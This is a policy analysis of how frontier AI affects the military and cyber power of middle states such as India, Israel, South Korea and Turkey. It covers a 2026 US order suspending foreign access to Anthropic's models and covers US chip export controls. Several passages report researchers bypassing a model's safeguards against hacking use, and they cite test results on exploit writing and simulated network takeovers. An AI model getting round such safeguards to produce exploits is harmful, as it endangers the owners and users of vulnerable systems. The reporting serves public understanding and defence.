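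Defenders can use the same months to prepare. A state whose companies have access to the newest models can look for flaws in its own software before its neighbours' hackers can. Other states can use the best publicly sold models. Companies used one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Governments can also share findings. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

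Six months is ample time to update a browser, which now gets new versions every week, but not to replace the control system of a power station. Flaws in weapons are even harder to fix because the buyer often cannot change the software. If an AI model found a flaw in the mission computer of India's Rafale fighters, India would need France to fix it, since France kept the source code.

### Israel, South Korea, India and Turkey

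Israel has the strongest base for hacking. Unit 8200 has the people and organisation that Smeets considers essential, and its veterans have founded many of the country's security companies. The unit would benefit greatly from the newest American models, but an open model such as GLM-5.3 adds less to what its experts can already do. Iran has fewer experts, so its hackers probably gain more from GLM-5.3. Israel may therefore lose some of its lead in finding software flaws while keeping its lead in exploiting them.

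South Korea faces an enemy that is unusually good at hacking for its size. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. North Korea has the organisation to carry out such attacks, and an open-weight model can give it more of the skilled labour it lacks. South Korea has much more to protect because far more of its economy runs on networks, though its wealth helps it pay for protection. This exposure is one reason South Korea is interested in having its own security model.

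India has a huge software workforce, which should help with the slow work of checking and installing fixes. But China, one of its rivals, makes the leading open models. Indian forces could run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, but they would be relying on a Chinese model to find Chinese intruders in their networks. The model might have been trained to overlook certain flaws, which is very hard to check. Pakistan can download the same model and might get better ones privately from China, as it got Chinese data in May 2025.

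Turkey's known operations are regional. In May 2025 Microsoft reported that a group linked to Turkey had used a zero-day in a little-known messaging program to spy on people connected with Kurdish forces in Iraq. Open models are more likely to find flaws in less-tested software like this than in Chrome, so Turkey can expect more successes without asking an American company for access. Its own institutions also run plenty of less-tested software, which exposes them to similar attacks.

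AI has made hacking easier for middle states, but they have probably fallen further behind the great powers for now, because the United States got the best tools first and China makes the models that others download. Between neighbours, open models help the less skilled side most, which threatens part of Israel's lead over Iran. India, South Korea and Turkey will gain on their neighbours only if they repair their own systems faster than those neighbours can learn to attack them.

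## The June 2026 US order cutting off foreign access

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, and the public version stayed off for 19 days. In the earlier cases, Turkey lost its cameras and Israel lost its cloud storage because a supplier's government or staff objected to how the buyer used them. Most of the customers affected by the June order had done nothing to provoke a refusal, and Anthropic wanted to keep serving them.

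### The sequence

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system. Fable 5 went on public sale with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find flaws in important software. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing, then built on the older Mythos Preview, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
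| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
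| 3 November | Indian officials say their cybersecurity agency has access to Mythos |

### Who had been let in

Anthropic did not name the countries its new partners came from. Business Today repeats a Financial Times list of 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The Financial Times got the list from one person familiar with the matter, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic said there were more than 15 countries, so at least two are missing from the list. Israel, Turkey and Ukraine are not on it, though any of them could be among the missing names. Turkey also belongs to NATO, which reportedly gained access as an organisation.

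Anthropic chose partners whose software could cause very large-scale harm if attacked, in most cases to more than 100 million people. Although this criterion is civilian, the partners appear to be mostly in countries friendly to the United States. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before starting, so some of the 150 may still have been waiting when the order came ten days later.

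### Why everyone lost access

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Many requests do not come directly from a person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies build the models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents that send requests by themselves. If an American bank's programming tool sends everything to Anthropic through one account, Anthropic can see that a request came from the bank, but not whether the engineer is an American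 in Ohio, an Indian on a work visa at the next desk or a contractor in Hyderabad.

Andrew Reddie, who runs a security research lab at Berkeley, notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Cutting off Americans too made the order more painful for Washington. But the practical problem was real, and Anthropic was losing business every day.

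The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by listing organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the listed organisations and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5. Such a list is easy to enforce because a provider knows who its customers are. It also gives governments an easy way to ration a model among allies, as they would in the Tiered Access world.

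### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Lutnick's concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

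Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find them. No tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards in general. Anthropic also argued that if the government withdrew every model with such a narrow weakness, no developer could release a new model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

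Anthropic was judging its own product, but its point about Kimi is hard to rebut. If a Chinese model could do the same work, the ban kept nothing from Chinese intelligence in this case. A better argument for the order is that only Fable 5's safeguards separated the public from a model as capable as Mythos 5, and Anthropic expects someone to find a general way around them eventually. An official who hears of a first weakness three days after release cannot know how serious it will prove.

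That could justify a pause, but it does much less to explain why the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, or Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and accepted that it would also refuse more harmless requests.

### Whether an answer to a prompt is an export

Export law was written for goods, software and technical information that leave the country. But Mythos 5 stayed on its servers, and foreign users only sent it questions and received answers.

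Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner everywhere.

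The department had also taken the opposite view of remote access in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software over the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to change that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Commerce could reply that access gives some of the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on a huge number of the model's answers. The essay argues that this argument is unlikely to succeed, because engineers can similarly reconstruct part of a program's source code from the finished version, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs. Lawfare, by contrast, found the government's legal framework at least "facially plausible".

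An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Since the department lifted the controls a week later, the courts may never rule on whether the order was legal. Doubts about its legality offer foreign governments little protection, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

### A request to OpenAI

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. This was the first time Washington had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It told the government who was taking part, but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026).

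The Commerce Department approved a wider release of GPT-5.6 after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

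The public waited 13 days for access, and OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. A delay like this may matter more to middle states in the long run than a ban. Hardly anyone protests, because there is no order to challenge in court and customers lose nothing they already use. During the delay, only the approved organisations, most of them presumably American, can use the newest model.

### India's wait

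India had been asking for Mythos since the spring. Anthropic told Indian officials that the US government would decide whether and when to share it, according to The Star's *Indian government, tech firms running tests for Mythos threat* (2026). India wanted to run the model in a secure facility, preferably in India, and had already chosen a site for tests with sensitive data. Its foreign ministry was leading the talks even before the June order.

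In early June a few Indian organisations gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) puts the number in single digits, from both government and business, and nobody has named them. The order of 12 June did not cover Mythos Preview, but it is unclear whether the organisations kept using it in the following weeks.

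India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, still had no access in July. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, said that India was negotiating with the United States for access and testing critical systems with other models in the meantime (IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026)). According to Ojasvi Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026), the ministry was also speeding up work on Indian frontier models.

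By 13 July India's CERT-In had a "war room" that used models other than Mythos to search code for flaws. Krishnan described this as a dry run for Mythos's arrival, and still named American export restrictions as an obstacle (IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026)). Washington had lifted the controls two weeks earlier, which restored everyone's access to Fable 5, but foreign organisations still needed Washington's cooperation to use Mythos 5.

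In early November it became public that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Ministry officials told PTI that testing would be slow, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem" (*India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, 2026). Testing a system with Mythos on a foreign company's servers requires sending the system's code there, which could show an outsider where a country's networks are weak. CERT-In is therefore starting with limited data in an isolated environment.

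A few weeks earlier, CERT-In had warned that AI agents were getting into confidential data. Each affected organisation found out only when the company that supplied the model told it, according to PTI's *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). Indian defenders may thus depend on foreign AI companies for warnings as well as tools.

### Sixty to seventy percent of Mythos

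Indian officials gave a reassuring figure for their substitutes, but its meaning changed as it spread. On 3 July Krishnan said that existing models could do 60 to 70 percent of the testing exercise. Ten days later the news agency reported that they offered 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capabilities. CyberPeace's *Building India's Cyber Shield* says the substitutes match 60 to 70 percent of the performance of the world's most advanced security systems.

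Krishnan's first version is the most believable. A testing exercise includes many tasks that don't need the best model, such as listing the software a ministry runs, looking for known flaws and checking that repairs work. A team could reasonably estimate that other models can do two-thirds of the tasks in the exercise.

The figure cannot show that the substitutes would find 60 to 70 percent of the flaws Mythos would find, because CERT-In did not have Mythos and so could not have compared it with the substitutes on its own systems. A single percentage can also hide very large differences, as the earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview illustrate.

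| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 as a share of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 16 | 22 | 73% |
| Working exploits for Firefox in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 | 1% |
| Complete takeovers of the simulated network | None | 3 in 10 attempts | 0% |

Opus 4.6 had 73 percent or 1 percent of the newer model's ability, depending on the measure. India's substitutes were probably better than Opus 4.6 by July, but how close they came to the newer model also depends on the measure. The flaws they miss are likely to be the hardest to find, and an attacker with a Mythos-class model needs only one of them.

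The substitutes may still have been enough for the time being. Software maintainers were already repairing flaws far more slowly than Mythos Preview found them. If Indian teams had more known flaws than they could fix in July, a better model would mostly have added to their backlog. CyberPeace describes the substitutes as "open-source and other" models. Washington cannot withdraw an open model that CERT-In has downloaded, but it could block the others as it blocked Mythos 5.

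### How allies responded

The order treated Britain, Canada and Australia, which share intelligence with the United States, the same as Russia and Iran. Politicians in several allied countries called it a wake-up call. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports both men's views.

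Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the most capable models were now in use in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity, and that these would decide who wins wars. He was right to worry about cybersecurity, but losing access to a frontier model would not ground the drones that have done the damage in Ukraine. Human pilots steer most of them, and small onboard AI models guide the rest.

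France acted fastest. Four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the government would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral, and that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French supplier, ChapsVision (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). ChapsVision replaces the American company Palantir, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency has made a similar change, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Four days is too short for an intelligence agency to choose a data system, so France must have prepared the change before June, but the order made it easier to defend in public.

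On 3 June, before the order, the EU also published a plan to triple its data centre capacity over five to seven years. The European Commission has not yet confirmed who will pay for it.

Few allies moved away from the United States, however. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and other AI supplies. On 1 July an EU spokesman said the bloc hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the meantime (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)). The United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to help set the controls. These governments objected to depending on American AI but still sought more access to it, which suggests they saw no equal alternative for hacking and cyber defence.

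An alternative to US models may be closer for ordinary work. A German Marshall Fund article cites reports that the best Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does. When the United States refused to sell armed drones, Turkey and China sold them instead. China could gain customers for its models in the same way, although a NATO army is unlikely to trust a Chinese model with its secrets.

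### Rules made by letter

The rules remain unsettled. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", and even after lifting the controls, the department kept the power to withdraw access.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the process before Congress (S&P Global (2026)). He said the bureau had not needed formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The main framework is an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler said he expected more rules, and that companies which ignored the voluntary route now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

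This gives an American company an incentive to cooperate, but it makes a foreign defence ministry's access depend on talks between the company and American officials, in which the ministry has no seat. The article published by the German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic forum to settle such disputes, and a wider coalition of countries that control important parts of the AI supply chain, with common standards for access. It describes the existing international export control groups as too slow because they decide by consensus. However, the United States has little reason to share decisions about access unless its partners can withhold something it needs.

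### What the weeks cost

No army is known to have lost a capability because of the order. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order came, too short a time for any military to come to rely on it. Most customers could manage without the newest model because Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available. A force that had started using Fable 5 could have gone back to the model it used the week before.

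Losing every American model at once, or losing even one during a war, would be more serious. Suppose an allied air force used a tool like the one that sped up threat warnings to American pilots in the war with Iran, and the tool ran on a model in an American data centre. A letter sent on a Friday evening to cut off access could return its pilots to 20-minute-old warnings that same night. Nineteen days without service is only about 5 percent of a year, but a supplier's government is most likely to intervene in a crisis, when the user most needs the model.

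The order and the restrictions around it probably had some effect on cyber defence. India's CERT-In got access to Mythos nearly seven months after the first American partners. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by a similar period, so CERT-In waited for permission about as long as it would have waited for an open-weight model as good as the one Americans had in April. Most of the delay came from Anthropic's caution and slow negotiations, and only a small part came from the ban on foreigners.

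The order slightly widened the gap in military power between middle states and the United States, mainly by showing that Washington can withdraw a frontier model overnight. It barely changed the balance between neighbouring states, because it cut off all foreigners alike. The choice of whom to readmit could change that balance more, and has so far favoured India over Pakistan, at least in network defence.

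## US export controls on AI chips

Export controls on chips act slowly because the chips that a country has already bought keep working, whereas a government can withdraw a model overnight, as Washington did in June 2026. Over several years, the controls affect how much computing power a state can build up, which models it can train and how many copies it can run on its own machines. The United States has strong control over the supply because American companies design most advanced AI chips and its export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

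### How the rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion calculations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024, does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It does twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so either speed gives the same TPP.

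The strictest controls cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have enough performance per square millimetre. Without the density test, a company could sell several small chips that together matched a big one.

Total processing performance (TPP) leaves out the speed of a chip's memory, which often limits how fast it can run a large language model. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, so it runs such models faster. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on sales to China in January, it set a separate limit on memory speed.

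### The cap of January 2025

In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on how much the US government trusted the destination. Companies from 18 partners, including South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Britain, could still buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost completely shut out. The rule limited the quantity of chips that could be exported to all other countries, including India, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine.

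The table converts the main limits for these rationed countries into H100s, at a TPP of 15,800 each.

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country's total for 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, by the end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
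| The same, during 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also puts the country cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Nvidia's B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so the cap would have allowed only about 22,000 B200s.

The bureau set the allowances for approved companies about one year, or one generation of models, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Its 2027 allowance of about 320,000 H100s is therefore also its forecast for the leading clusters in 2026. That number is more than six times what an entire capped country could have bought over three years. The bureau made this forecast in January 2025, so the largest American clusters today may be bigger or smaller.

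The cap would still have allowed large AI training runs. A country that put all 50,000 chips in one place and ran them at 40 percent of their theoretical speed would have completed 10²⁶ calculations in about two months. The rule also placed export controls on closed models trained with more computation than that. In practice, universities, hospitals, banks and the armed forces would all have wanted a share of the chips.

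*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that every capped country got the same chip allowance, so India got no more than Pakistan. The allowance would have been one H100 for every 200 Israelis but one for every 29,000 Indians. *Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, noted that Singapore, a trusted American partner, was in the same group as Yemen.

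The rule limited who could own computing power in a country more than how much the country could use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips belonging to approved companies did not count against the country cap. An approved American cloud company could place up to 7 percent of its computing power in any one capped country. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put 70,000 in India, more than India's whole cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the aim was for the world's AI to run on "American rails".

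### What replaced the cap

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule burdened industry and caused tension with partners it had relegated to "second-tier" status.

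For the next year and a half, Washington mostly made separate arrangements with companies and governments. A presidential order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers whole packages of chips, models and security, with government help on financing. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would let G42, a state-linked Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each company's approval was equivalent to over 70,000 H100s, again more than the abandoned cap for a whole country.

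Policy towards China also loosened. Since January 2026 the bureau has considered sales of chips such as the H200 to Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. This followed President Trump's announcement that he would allow such sales in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Biden administration had wanted to ration such chips to India, whose strongest rival, China, could now buy them with a licence.

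Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supplies, began in December 2025. Israel, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and India signed in February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi. A US under secretary of state called India's signing a rejection of "weaponized dependency", but in Gupta's view India accepted a place in a supply chain it does not control. Membership doesn't guarantee access to chips, since the United States began requiring licences for chip sales to Singapore in November 2026.

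That requirement is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need licences, because the bureau says the risk of chips ending up with the wrong buyers is unusually high there. American companies can still ship chips to their own data centres in these countries if the exporter reports it, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

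The other main change restricts rented computing power. American officials had long treated cloud access as outside export law, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not have bought, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A data centre now needs a licence to supply Chinese companies, or others from embargoed countries, with more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s.

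### Where each state stands

The November rule also restored the licence requirements that applied before 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those requirements cover exports to any country on certain American lists of security, missile or arms-embargo risks, unless the country is also on one of two lists of trusted partners, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The table applies that test to the lists in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

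| State | Under the Diffusion Rule | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Favoured partner | No licence needed |
| India | Capped | No licence needed |
| Turkey | Capped | No licence needed |
| Israel | Capped | No licence needed, because its trusted status outweighs its place on the missile list |
| Ukraine | Capped | No licence needed |
| Pakistan | Capped | Licence needed |
| Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Capped | Licence needed |
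| United Arab Emirates | Capped | Approved companies and government bodies only |
| Iran | Barred | Barred |

The middle states most threatened by the cap can now, in principle, buy freely, but they have no lasting guarantee of access. Commerce can require a new licence by private letter, as it did with Anthropic's models, and nothing obliges Nvidia to serve one customer before another. Gupta writes that politics influenced which countries received early shipments of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2025. South Korea has some protection that the others lack, because its companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

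The lists also treat neighbours differently. Pakistan needs a licence but India does not, and Armenia needs one but Turkey does not. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have given all four the same cap, so scrapping it gave India an advantage over Pakistan.

### India's chips and the Emirates' money

According to Gupta, India's government has put more than 38,000 AI chips into use through its IndiaAI Mission, all of them foreign. If they were all H100s, they would have used up three-quarters of the abandoned cap, leaving the rest for private companies through 2027. The programme uses several kinds of chip, so the true share could be higher or lower.

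Thirty-eight thousand chips are plenty for adapting an open-weight model to the army's needs, but they don't form a frontier cluster. Several private cloud companies hold them and rent them to start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices, whereas a company that trains a large model needs thousands of chips in one building, with fast connections between them, for weeks at a time. Gupta also reports that 90 percent of India's AI computing runs on American servers. Indian officials can direct the government-backed chips to urgent military work in a crisis, but they have much less control over servers that an American company owns, as Israel's Unit 8200 found with Microsoft.

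In February 2026 India also turned to the United Arab Emirates, a country of about ten million people. Joshi describes an agreement under which the Emirati company G42 will establish an 8-exaflop supercomputer (8 billion billion calculations a second) in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras. If that figure refers to 16-bit calculations, the machine will match about 8,000 H100s, roughly a fifth of the number of chips in the government programme. It will be one of India's most powerful AI machines. The UAE is providing the money and the chips are American, but the data will stay in India under Indian rules.

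The Emirates reached this position even though American law had treated them less favourably than India. Until July 2026 they were on the missile list and needed licences for advanced chips. India had been exempt before the Diffusion Rule, and the rule's worldwide requirement never bound it in practice. But the Emirates had money, cheap energy and a government prepared to accept American conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* gives military reasons for the July upgrade, citing the Emirates' status as a major defence partner and their support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The upgrade also ended restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes.

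Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the rule lets only listed parties in the Emirates receive certain advanced chips without a licence. Commerce used a similar list to restore some organisations' access to Mythos 5. By changing the list, Washington can easily reward or punish one company without changing its policy towards the whole country. Chips in the Emirates are within range of Iranian drones, which have already hit Amazon's data centres there.

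### Do chip limits hold down military power?

US export controls on AI chips hardly affect the weapons that have helped weaker states most. Ukraine's drone guidance runs on cheap chips far less powerful than those the controls cover, and Iran has used drones to keep the Strait of Hormuz almost closed despite a near-total embargo.

Intelligence work needs more computing power, though perhaps still well within Israel's cap. Unit 8200's stated aim of "a million calls an hour" allows an estimate. If the average call lasts three minutes, a million calls contain 50,000 hours of speech. If one advanced chip can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, 500 chips could keep up with a whole population's phone calls. Even if the need were ten times higher, the 5,000 chips would have taken up only a tenth of Israel's cap.

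An army could also run AI agents on a modest scale. At eight advanced chips per copy of GLM-5.3, an army with 4,000 chips, or 8 percent of a national cap, could run 500 copies at once, each handling many tasks.

When the bureau first restricted chip sales to China in 2022, it reasoned that even small quantities could help Chinese forces with planning, logistics, radar, jamming and intercepting signals. It therefore treats 760 H100s' worth of rented computing as significant for a Chinese company. India's cap would have been 66 times as large. The bureau designed the cap to keep other countries from training frontier models and to make it harder for chips to leak to China. It would have been a very loose limit on the armed forces of India or Israel.

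A total ban is much tighter. Iran cannot legally buy any of these chips, and a state that has to smuggle them will struggle to assemble several thousand of the same type and keep them in repair. Iran might therefore be unable to analyse intercepted calls or search software for flaws on the scale that Israel can. This military disadvantage is hard to observe, and nobody has separated it from Iran's many others.

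The number of chips a state has matters most in a direct contest with a great power, because an opponent with 50 times as many can try far more approaches at once. According to May 2025 figures, all countries other than the United States and China together had about a tenth of the world's capacity in large AI clusters, too little for any middle state to win a contest decided by scale.

Export controls do not necessarily cause this gap. At the $30,000 a chip assumed earlier, filling a 50,000-chip cap would cost $1.5 billion before buildings and electricity. Most middle states would run out of money well before reaching the cap. It would have mattered if one of them had decided to spend as much as an American laboratory does, but South Korea, which has the strongest AI industry among them, was exempt.

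### Chinese chips and the risk of driving buyers away

A state that cannot buy American chips can look for Chinese ones, but the American government tried to prevent this on the same day that it abandoned the cap. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. A bank in Ankara or a telephone company in Mumbai that relies on American suppliers has much more to lose by ignoring this guidance than an army that already depends on Chinese weapons, such as Pakistan's.

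Supply is probably a bigger obstacle for now. Outside estimates put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 780 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 12,500, four-fifths of the H100's. That would be enough to transcribe calls or run GLM-5.3. But Chinese companies need large numbers of these chips themselves, and China's factories cannot get the best chipmaking equipment. Still, a few thousand chips for a friendly army would be a small share of output, and China already arms Pakistan.

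Open-weight models also weaken chip limits. A state that uses them needs chips only to run the model, not to train it, and training requires the largest clusters. The Diffusion Rule deliberately left open-weight models uncontrolled. As smaller models improve, a state can also do more with the same number of chips. But a state short of chips can still run fewer copies than a rich rival.

Critics argue that the limits drive countries towards China. One precedent is the American refusal to sell armed drones, which left the market to Turkey and China. The Trump administration's complaint about "second-tier" partners reflects a similar worry. If China can offer chips, models and data centres without a cap, a state that feels insulted by Washington may take them, and its armed forces would then depend on Beijing.

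There is little evidence so far that export controls drive countries away from American chips. Washington never enforced the country caps, so they could not have driven anyone away. Since then India has joined Pax Silica and the Emirates have moved closer to Washington, and both still build with American chips. Joshi cites a Center for a New American Security finding that Nvidia alone supplied the processors for 52 percent of the national AI infrastructure projects the center tracked. American chips are still better than Chinese ones, which are also scarce, so Washington can impose conditions that would have lost it sales in the drone market, where customers could find a cheap substitute that did the job. The November licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will be a better test, but it is only a few weeks old.

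American chip controls have so far done little to widen the gap between middle states and the United States, because India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey can all buy chips without country limits and mainly lack money. Iran is the exception, since the embargo has probably held back its intelligence work and hacking, though not its drones. Between neighbours, the current rules favour India over Pakistan and Israel over Iran, but Chinese chips could reduce India's advantage.

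## South Korea's memory chips and home-built models

South Korea can buy American AI chips without a licence, and two of its companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that each of those chips needs beside its processor. The Carnegie writers advised middle states to hold a place in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without, and no other country in this group comes closer to that. South Korea is therefore a good test of whether such a place brings military power or reliable access to the best models.

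### Why AI chips need special memory

Ordinary memory chips, called DRAM, sit some distance from the processor on a circuit board, and a limited number of connections carry data between them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also uses DRAM, but manufacturers stack the chips and place them close to the processor, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The short distance allows thousands of connections, so data moves much faster.

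Language models need this speed because they produce text one word fragment at a time, and a simple model has to read all its parameters from memory for each fragment. Nvidia's H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can read a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters about 48 times a second. Each fragment takes about 140 billion calculations, which the processor could do 7,000 times a second, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for data. With ordinary server memory, which is roughly a tenth as fast, it would produce about five fragments a second.

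Operators reduce the waiting by answering many users at once, since one pass through the parameters then serves all of them. But the chip must also keep every user's conversation in memory, so it needs more HBM.

### Two Korean companies and one American

Only three companies sell HBM in large amounts. The table shows their shares of worldwide revenue, taken from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The last column adds up to 101 percent because of rounding.

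| Company | April–June 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 21% | 18% |
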